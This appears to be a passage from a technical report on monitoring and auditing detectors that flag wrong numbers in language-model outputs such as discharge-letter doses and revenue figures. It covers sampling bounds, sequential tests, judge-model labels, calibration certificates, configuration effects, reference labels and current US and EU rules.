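Suppose a detector flags 1,000 of 10,000 numbers in a month, and reviewers find that 200 of the flagged ones are wrong. A random sample of 300 from the 9,000 unflagged numbers contains 3 errors, or 1%. At that rate, the detector missed about 90 errors and caught 200 of roughly 290, or 69%. The 95% interval for the 1% error rate is 0.2% to 2.9%, so the detector may have caught between 43% and 91% of the errors.

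Finding no errors in a sample of unflagged numbers doesn't prove that all unflagged numbers are correct. If a share p of them is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in a sample of n is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit on p of about 3/n, with 95% confidence. An error-free sample of 300 therefore gives an upper limit of about 1%, and lowering the limit to 0.2% requires an error-free sample of about 1,500. The table shows how much larger the sample must be if it does contain errors.

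| Errors found | Sample needed for a limit of 1% | Sample needed for a limit of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 1,497 |
| 1 | 473 | about 2,370 |
| 2 | 628 | about 3,150 |

At five minutes each, 1,500 checks take 125 hours. The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they notice only 80%, a sample of 300 with no errors found puts the limit at 1.25% instead of 1%. Reviewers also need an accurate reference. In the example with outdated records, they would find none of the 40 additional errors by comparing the letters with those records.

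A deployed system may produce too few outputs to set a useful upper limit on its error rate. *Governed Sovereign RAG for Public Administration* (Cruz Degante, 2026) describes an assistant that answers questions about official procedures and fees in the Mexican state of Tlaxcala. The assistant uses document-search scores rather than token probabilities to decide whether to answer, and a program checks generated fees against the official record. In eight weeks, it handled 380 queries, mostly with fixed templates. A language model wrote 40 of the answers, and human auditors found no invented amounts in them, but the upper limit on the rate of invented amounts was still 8.8%. At five generated answers a week, collecting 300 would take more than a year.

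The true error rate can also be higher than the observed one. On a test set of 310 company filings, the audit system in *VERA-8B* (2026) handled 258 without human review and got 5 of them wrong (1.94%). The 95% upper limit on that error rate is about 4%. The system did not receive a certificate because the calibration evidence was not strong enough under its rules.

When one task produces few errors, pooling its results with those from related tasks can help reveal a problem. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) gives an example in which discharge summaries, notes of conversations and patient instructions each show only occasional problems, but the pooled results reveal a shared weakness with long inputs. A pooled error rate can also hide a problem in one task, so a hospital should still report the error rate for doses separately.

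### Tests that a team can read at any time

A test's 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single use. If nothing changes and the team repeats the test every month on new data, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%. Testing more often raises that chance further. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, simulated monitoring a language model that grades other models' answers. A standard test repeated after every new observation raised a false alarm in 75% of unchanged streams on one dataset and 67% on another.

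Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, give a test that allows constant checking. Before release, the team labels a sample and calculates U, an upper limit on the error rate. In use, it recalculates Lₜ, a lower limit on the average error rate so far, after every new label. The rule is to raise an alarm when

Lₜ > U + tolerance

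The lower limit Lₜ is set low enough to hold at all times simultaneously. If U has a 5% chance of being wrong and Lₜ has a 5% chance of ever being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 10%, however often the test is checked. The tolerance prevents alarms over increases in error that are too small to matter. Because the test tracks errors rather than inputs, a harmless change such as the new ward would not set it off.

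A simpler calculation gives the same kind of protection. Suppose 21 of 1,000 unflagged numbers were wrong before release, so U is about 3%, and the team tolerates one more percentage point. It wants an alarm if the error rate exceeds 4%. The team starts with a value of 1 and updates it after each randomly sampled number:

- if the number is wrong, multiply the value by 0.08 / 0.04 = 2
- if the number is right, multiply the value by 0.92 / 0.96 = 0.958

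These factors compare an error rate of 8% with one of 4%. As long as the true rate is 4% or less, the value does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. Statisticians call such a running value an e-process. *CELEUS* (2026) states the general rule that raising an alarm when the value reaches 1/α keeps the probability of a false alarm to at most α.

After 100 checks with 8 errors, the value is 5.1. With 10 errors it is 22, which is high enough to raise an alarm. If the true error rate rises to 8% at the start, the alarm comes after about 200 checks on average. Detecting a rise takes much longer when errors are rare. A similar test would need roughly 4,000 checks to detect a rise from 0.2% to 0.4%.

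Long periods of good results can also delay an alarm. The running value may have fallen almost to zero by the time the detector gets worse, and Podkopaev and Ramdas's average still includes all the earlier results. Control charts, which factories have long used to monitor production, avoid this problem. In the CUSUM chart, the team resets the value to 1 whenever it falls below 1. CUSUM is short for "cumulative sum", because the chart adds logarithms instead of multiplying the factors.

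A control chart will eventually raise a false alarm, so the team chooses how often to accept one. With an alarm level of 1,000 instead of 20, the average gap between false alarms is at least 1,000 checks. The chart would then take about 400 checks to detect a rise to 8%.

### Adding labels from another model

A second language model can label many more outputs than people can, but its labels contain errors. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a small number of true labels to correct for these errors. In its simplest form, the estimate is

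error rate = second model's rate on unlabelled outputs + (true rate − second model's rate) on labelled outputs

Suppose a second model marks 5% of 1,500 unflagged numbers as wrong. In a separate sample of 100, it marks 4 as wrong, but people who check the same 100 find 6. The corrected estimate of the error rate among unflagged numbers is 5% + (6% − 4%) = 7%. If the second model is unreliable, the method can give its labels less weight.

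Zhang and colleagues tested this on a small model answering questions that became harder partway through. Each time step provided one true label and 15 unlabelled answers. The average error rate passed the tolerated level at step 280. The alarm came at step 530 with true labels alone, at about step 500 with the combined method, and at about step 450 when the combined method used GPT-4.1 as the second model. Even the earliest alarm came about 170 steps after the error rate passed the tolerated level.

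The second model may itself change. Li checks for this in a judge model by having it regrade, at regular intervals, a fixed set of answers that people have already graded. The answers stay the same, so a change in their scores must come from the judge. Li tested this by replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge. With 200 fixed answers, one inserted after every five new items, the test detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on the other. With 50 answers, one after every 20 new items, it detected the change in 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. A hospital could use a set of old letters with verified doses for the same purpose.

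### Labels that arrive late

Some labels arrive without anyone drawing a sample of outputs to check. A pharmacist may correct a dose several days after the model wrote it, and a company may restate its revenue a year later. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) includes human corrections among the signals a monitor can track. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test also accepts labels in delayed batches. Its limit on false alarms still holds, but it can't raise an alarm until the labels arrive.

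Recent months look better than they are because pharmacists have not yet found some of their errors. Suppose pharmacists corrected 12 doses in January's letters within 30 days and 20 within 90 days. If they corrected 15 doses in March's letters within 30 days, March is slightly worse than January at the same age, although a chart of total corrections would show a fall from 20 to 15.

Late corrections also don't reveal every error, and companies are more likely to restate large errors than small ones. Corrections to unflagged numbers therefore give only a minimum count of the errors the detector missed, so they can supplement a random sample but not replace it.

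Hospitals sometimes use later documents as labels. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) reports that radiologists often resist requests to verify AI results in real time, so the final radiology report has been used instead. For doses, the pharmacy's dispensing record might work the same way, if the pharmacy does not work from the same faulty list.

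Feedback from users is even harder to turn into an error rate. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, analysed 107 comments on Hyperscribe, a deployed system that turns recordings of appointments into updates to the patient's record. The share of comments reporting errors fell from 79% in September to 30% in December, as engineers fixed the problems clinicians had reported. This suggests the system improved, but the percentages exclude notes that nobody commented on. Wrong numbers were not among the five main themes in the comments, so a rare dosing error could easily go unnoticed in this kind of feedback.

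### Responding to an alarm

The first response to an alarm from unlabelled data should be a quick round of labelling, with a full review of the affected documents if an error could do serious harm. The best next step depends on which numbers are wrong. The recommendations in this table are inferred from the examples above, not from tests.

| What the new labels show | Response |
|---|---|
| More false alarms, no rise in misses | recalibrate and set a new baseline |
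| More misses just above the threshold | use a stricter threshold, then recalibrate |
| More misses among the highest scores | review everything and look for the cause |
| Too few labels to tell | keep full review for the affected documents |

A stricter threshold is quick to apply, but it helps only if low scores still indicate errors. Saeed and colleagues tested switching to one after an alarm, on streams where the target was for at most 10% of accepted answers to be wrong. On general exam questions, the switch lowered the share of streams that missed the target from 98% to 44% for a small model and from 100% to 84% for a larger one. On requests to a digital assistant, the small model's share rose from 20% to 38%. There, the stricter threshold reduced the number of accepted answers without making them more reliable.

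A stricter threshold would also help little while the records were outdated. If the hospital accepted only doses that scored 0.99, it would still miss 44 of the 80 errors. The error rate among accepted doses would rise from 60 in 900 (6.7%) to 44 in 400 (11%). The hospital would have to check every dose against the current prescription until it had repaired the records.

Recalibration requires labelled examples from after the change, and the team should test the new threshold on examples it did not use to set it. Saeed and colleagues set new thresholds with 160 labelled examples for each kind of data, again with a target of 10%. The small model's error rate among accepted answers was 11.6% on familiar data. The researchers call thresholds set with so few examples fragile.

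Shah and colleagues require each change to Hyperscribe to pass a controlled experiment before release. They tested seven versions on the same 823 cases, for about $3,600 in computing per version. Clinicians also spent 919 hours reviewing the case materials and sample notes and writing the marking criteria. A smaller team could run a similar test on a fixed set of verified letters or accounts, if it adds examples of the change that caused the alarm. After releasing a repaired detector, the team needs a new baseline and a new sample of unflagged numbers, because the old limit on misses applied to the old threshold.

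## What should an audit of such a detector test and record?

An audit is an independent check of a detector at one point in time, such as before release or after a change of model, whereas continuous sampling follows the detector while it is in use. The audit should establish whether the detector lets through few enough wrong numbers in the documents people use it on. The people who built the detector should not audit it. US bank regulators write in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) that reviewers of a model need relevant expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made.

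### What to settle in advance

The auditors should write down five things before they see any results. This table gives two invented examples.

| | Doses in discharge letters | Revenue in summaries of annual reports |
|---|---|---|
| Target population | every dose in letters from the medical wards, January to March | every revenue figure in summaries from the spring reporting season |
| Wrong number | any difference from the signed prescription after converting units | any difference from the filed figure beyond correct rounding, or a wrong currency, scale or year |
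| Threshold | review below 0.98 | review below 0.95 |
| Cost of a miss | $20,000 | $400 |
| Labels | pharmacists check letters that the developers have never used | accountants check summaries that the developers have never used |

Whether a detector passes an audit can depend on which errors count as wrong numbers. Suppose auditors check 1,000 unflagged revenue figures and find 2 with wrong digits, 4 with the right digits in the wrong scale, and 5 with faulty rounding. The 95% upper limit on the error rate is 0.6% if only wrong digits count, 1.2% if scale errors count too, and 1.8% if all three count. If the company tolerates an error rate of at most 1%, the detector passes only if scale and rounding errors are excluded. Someone who chose the definition after seeing these counts could therefore choose whether the detector passes.

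The cost of a miss sets the error rate that the audit should tolerate. If a check costs $2 and a miss costs $400, the limit is 0.5%. To show with 95% confidence that unflagged numbers meet this limit on average, the audit has to check 598 of them and find no errors. Doses would need the 30,000 error-free labels mentioned earlier, so most dose audits would have to report too little evidence to show that the limit is met.

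Testing a detector on the same labels used to tune it makes it look better than it is. Afrin and Shihab measured a similar effect in their audit of 1,176 transfers. The correlation between the accuracy gap and the harm done by Platt scaling was a weak 0.25 when the two were measured on separate labels, but would have been 0.44 if they had shared labels.

### A certificate that can only reject

A hospital might want to know whether it can use a calibration map from a public benchmark on its own letters. Afrin and Shihab's failure certificate can show that it should not. The certificate is a lower bound on the map's calibration error in the target domain:

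error ≥ |Aₜ − Aₛ| − |Cₜ − Cₛ| − |Aₛ − Cₛ| − 4εₛ − 2εₜ

A is the share of outputs that are right and C is the average confidence after mapping, both measured on the audit sample. The letters s and t stand for the source and target domains. The first term is the change in accuracy. The second subtracts any change in confidence, because confidence that falls along with accuracy does no harm. The third subtracts the error the map already had in the source domain. If the result is negative, the bound is zero.

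Each ε is a margin for sampling error. The source averages appear four times in the formula and the target averages twice, which gives four source margins and two target margins. With n labels in a domain and K candidate maps,

ε = √(ln(4(K + 1)/δ) / 2n)

where δ is the tolerated chance that any of the bounds is wrong. For six maps and δ = 5%, a margin of 0.05 takes 1,266 labels. With only one map it still takes about 1,015.

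In an invented example, a model gets 80% of a benchmark right and the map gives an average confidence of 80%. In the hospital's letters, only 35% of the numbers are right, but the average confidence is still 78%. Before the margins are subtracted, the lower bound on the error is 0.45 − 0.02 − 0 = 0.43. With 1,266 labels in each domain, the six margins add up to 0.30, so the error must be at least 0.13. If the hospital tolerates an error of 0.10, the certificate rejects the map. If 50% of the hospital's numbers were right instead, the bound after subtracting the margins would be zero and the certificate would not reject the map, even though its average confidence would be 28 points too high.

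Afrin and Shihab tested the certificate on simulated populations built from their real records, with a tolerance of 0.10. The table shows how many harmful maps the certificate detected. The margins follow from the formula.

| Labels per domain | Sum of the six margins | Harmful maps detected |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.89 | 0% |
| 128 | 0.94 | 0% |
| 512 | 0.47 | 2.3% |
| 1,024 | 0.33 | 12.8% |

With 128 labels or fewer, the margins plus the tolerance exceed 1, so no result could lead to a rejection. The bound was never too high in these simulations, but it was usually far too low to be useful.

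An auditor can never use the certificate to approve a map, because the certificate uses only averages. In target B, the earlier example where the scores rank the outputs backwards, the averages match those in the source domain, so the bound is zero even with unlimited labels.

Auditors would catch more bad maps with the same target labels if they compared a map's average confidence directly with the accuracy in the target domain. Afrin and Shihab also prove that the map's calibration error is at least the gap between the two. This bound needs no source labels and only two margins. In the case where 50% of the numbers are right, it gives 0.28 − 0.10 = 0.18, which is enough to reject the map. The bound can't justify approving a map, because approving a detector requires an upper limit on harm, such as the limit on the share of unflagged numbers that are wrong.

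### Which settings and versions to record

A calibrated threshold can fail even if the model and the documents stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, changed only two settings for running a model, temperature (which makes the probabilities more or less extreme) and quantisation (which stores the network's values with fewer bits to save memory). They combined four temperatures (0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2) with three levels of precision (16, 8 and 4 bits) to get twelve configurations. They tested eight models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on four datasets, where the models chose from a list of options or categories.

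For each configuration, they set a conformal cutoff meant to produce answer sets that contain the right option 90% of the time. They then applied the cutoffs to each model at 4 bits and temperature 0.5. The table shows how often the sets contained the right option, averaged over the eight models. The last column uses the least suitable cutoff for each model.

| Dataset | Cutoff from the same settings | Cutoffs from the other 11, average | Worst of the other 11 |
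|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBPedia-14 (sorting texts into 14 categories) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |
| MobileActions (phone commands) | 90.1% | 89.7% | 88.2% |

The loss on MMLU-Pro is as large as many of the losses from a change of domain. The effect of changing settings was also hard to predict. On DBPedia-14, cutoffs from other settings lowered the average to 79.5% for Qwen2.5-3B but raised it to 94.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that temperature and quantisation can each cause a loss without the other. Their effects cannot be separated using the averages in the table, because nine of the eleven other configurations also had a different temperature.

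Temperature can change whether a detector flags a digit. Suppose a digit has a probability of 0.90 at temperature 1, and its only rival has 0.10. At temperature 0.5, the odds of 9 to 1 become 81 to 1, so the probability rises to 0.988. A threshold of 0.95 flags the digit at temperature 1 and accepts it at 0.5, although the model is no more likely to be right. This applies if the software reports probabilities after adjusting for temperature, so auditors need to find out whether it does. The study did not test thresholds on written numbers, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

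One remedy in the study was to calibrate separately for each configuration and use the most cautious cutoff. This restored the 90% target in nearly all cases but made the answer sets larger. A hospital that switches between configurations could likewise use its strictest threshold and accept more false alarms.

An audit result therefore applies only to the configuration that the auditors tested. Their record should include:

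- the exact version of the model, its quantisation, and the software that runs it
- the temperature and other sampling settings, and whether reasoning was on
- the full prompt and the required output format
- how many alternatives per token the interface returned, and whether it adjusted them for temperature
- the rule for combining a number's tokens, the calibration map and the threshold
- the document templates, the dates, and how the auditors drew the sample
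- the raw outputs with their token probabilities

Doula and Mühlhäuser also recommend stating whether the configuration is fixed in use, varies in known proportions, or is unknown when an answer arrives. Auditors may be unable to find out the quantisation of a model that runs on a provider's servers. They should then record it as unknown and keep the raw outputs, so that a later test on the same inputs can reveal a change.

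The record should also cover outputs without a usable score. In Afrin and Shihab's audit, one judge model failed to return a readable number for 20.6% of answers, and the software gave these a confidence of 0.5. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning moved the overall failure rate between 1.8% and 10.7%. Forcing the models to write only digits fixed the problem for two judges but caused it for two others. A detector has the same problem when an interface returns no log-probabilities for some numbers. The audit should count these numbers as unflagged unless the detector sends them to review.

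### The choice of reference

Labels can be wrong, as the faulty calculators in MedCalc-Bench showed. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) measured how much the source of the labels changes a reported error rate for models that turn questions into SQL database queries. The system they tested drew 50 queries per question, grouped those that returned the same result, and used the share in the largest group as its confidence. It then set a confidence threshold so that at most 10% of all questions would get a wrong answer, with withheld answers not counted as errors.

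The usual way to label an answer is to run the model's query and a reference query on the benchmark's database and compare the results. This method is lenient because two queries with different meanings can return the same result by chance. A stricter method requires the results to match on dozens of databases. Liu and colleagues applied both methods, and also had two SQL experts judge every distinct answer from two of the models without seeing the other labels. The table shows the share of questions answered wrongly under each kind of label. The threshold was always calibrated on the lenient labels.

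| Source of the labels | XiYan-32B | Kwai-32B |
|---|---|---|
| One database | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| Many databases | 13.0% | 20.3% |
| Two experts | 20.0% | 17.2% |

Both systems met the 10% target under the usual labels, but their error rates were about twice as high, or nearly so, when experts judged the answers. The stricter labelling method could not safely replace the experts, because it understated their error rate for one model and overstated it for the other. These figures use the stricter labels where the experts could not judge an answer because the question was unclear. Handling those cases in other ways changed the size of the gap between the experts and the usual labels, but the experts' error rate was always higher.

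Liu and colleagues estimate that 17.5% of the 508 questions had a defective reference query. One question asked for the phone number of a student called Timmothy Ward, but the reference query searched for the name in lower case and found nothing, so a correct answer looked wrong. Another reference query sorted fuel economy figures alphabetically because they were stored as text, and it named the wrong car as the most economical.

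Liu and colleagues repeated the test with six confidence scores, two of which used only the log-probabilities of the query's tokens. Moving from the lenient labels to the stricter ones raised the measured error rate for all six scores, including these two, by 2.7 to 10.2 percentage points across four models.

The labels also affected which detector looked best. The other four scores depend on how the queries are grouped, and each ranked answers better when the labels came from the same databases as the groups. For XiYan-32B, the score built on many databases beat the one built on a single database by 8.3 AUROC points when the labels also came from many databases. With the experts' labels, it led by only 1.5 points, which could have been due to chance. A hospital could similarly overrate a recalculation check if it tested the check against labels from the same calculation program, because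 any formula error in the program would count as correct.

These results concern database queries, but doses and revenue figures can also have more than one reference, and the references can disagree. A dose can match the medication list but differ from the signed prescription, and a revenue figure can match the original filing but differ from the restated one. The auditors should name the reference they used and have a second person independently check a sample of it. The two SQL experts agreed on whether the answer was right or wrong for 97.9% of 1,028 answers, so reviewers can agree closely when the question is clear.

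### What the rules require in late 2026

The main duties that the European Union's AI Act sets for "high-risk" systems do not yet apply. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to the National Law Review. For AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028, as the law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

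As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to record events automatically (Article 12). The provider must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, state in the instructions what the accuracy is and how it was measured (Article 15), and monitor performance after sale (Article 72). None of these articles mentions confidence scores, so a log that met them might omit token probabilities, in which case an auditor could not reconstruct why a number went unflagged. The stand-alone high-risk category includes uses such as recruitment and credit assessment, so a tool that only summarises annual reports would probably fall outside it.

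US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk in April 2026. The new guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it. It excludes generative AI, so it does not cover the language model itself. It might still cover a trained detector, because it applies to statistical methods that turn data into quantitative estimates, including AI that is not generative. A simple rule with a fixed threshold might not qualify.

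For the models its guidance covers, the Federal Reserve describes validation before first use, comparison of outputs with real outcomes, and continued monitoring as products, clients or data change. The guidance recommends further analysis when a bank extends a model beyond its original use, which fits a detector that moves from benchmark questions to company accounts. It also says banks should validate models they buy, even if the vendor withholds the code or data. It recommends documentation and an inventory of models but does not specifically require banks to log each output, and its sections on validation and monitoring do not mention confidence scores. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, announced the regulators' request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

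The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as a device. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final guidance for manufacturers who expect to change an AI device after approval. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and their likely impact. Once the FDA has reviewed the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each. For a detector, the plan could cover a new threshold or a refitted map, and set the size of the labelled sample and the highest acceptable error rate in advance. The FDA's summary of the guidance does not mention logging or confidence scores.

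The FDA published its broader guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), as a draft marked "Not for Implementation". It has put the final version on the B-list of its planned guidance.

These recommendations may not apply to some dosing tools, either because the tools do not count as devices or because the FDA chooses not to enforce the device rules for them. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency extended this non-enforcement policy in January 2026 to software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions for exemption. A hospital should therefore determine its system's legal status before relying on a regulator's review instead of an audit.
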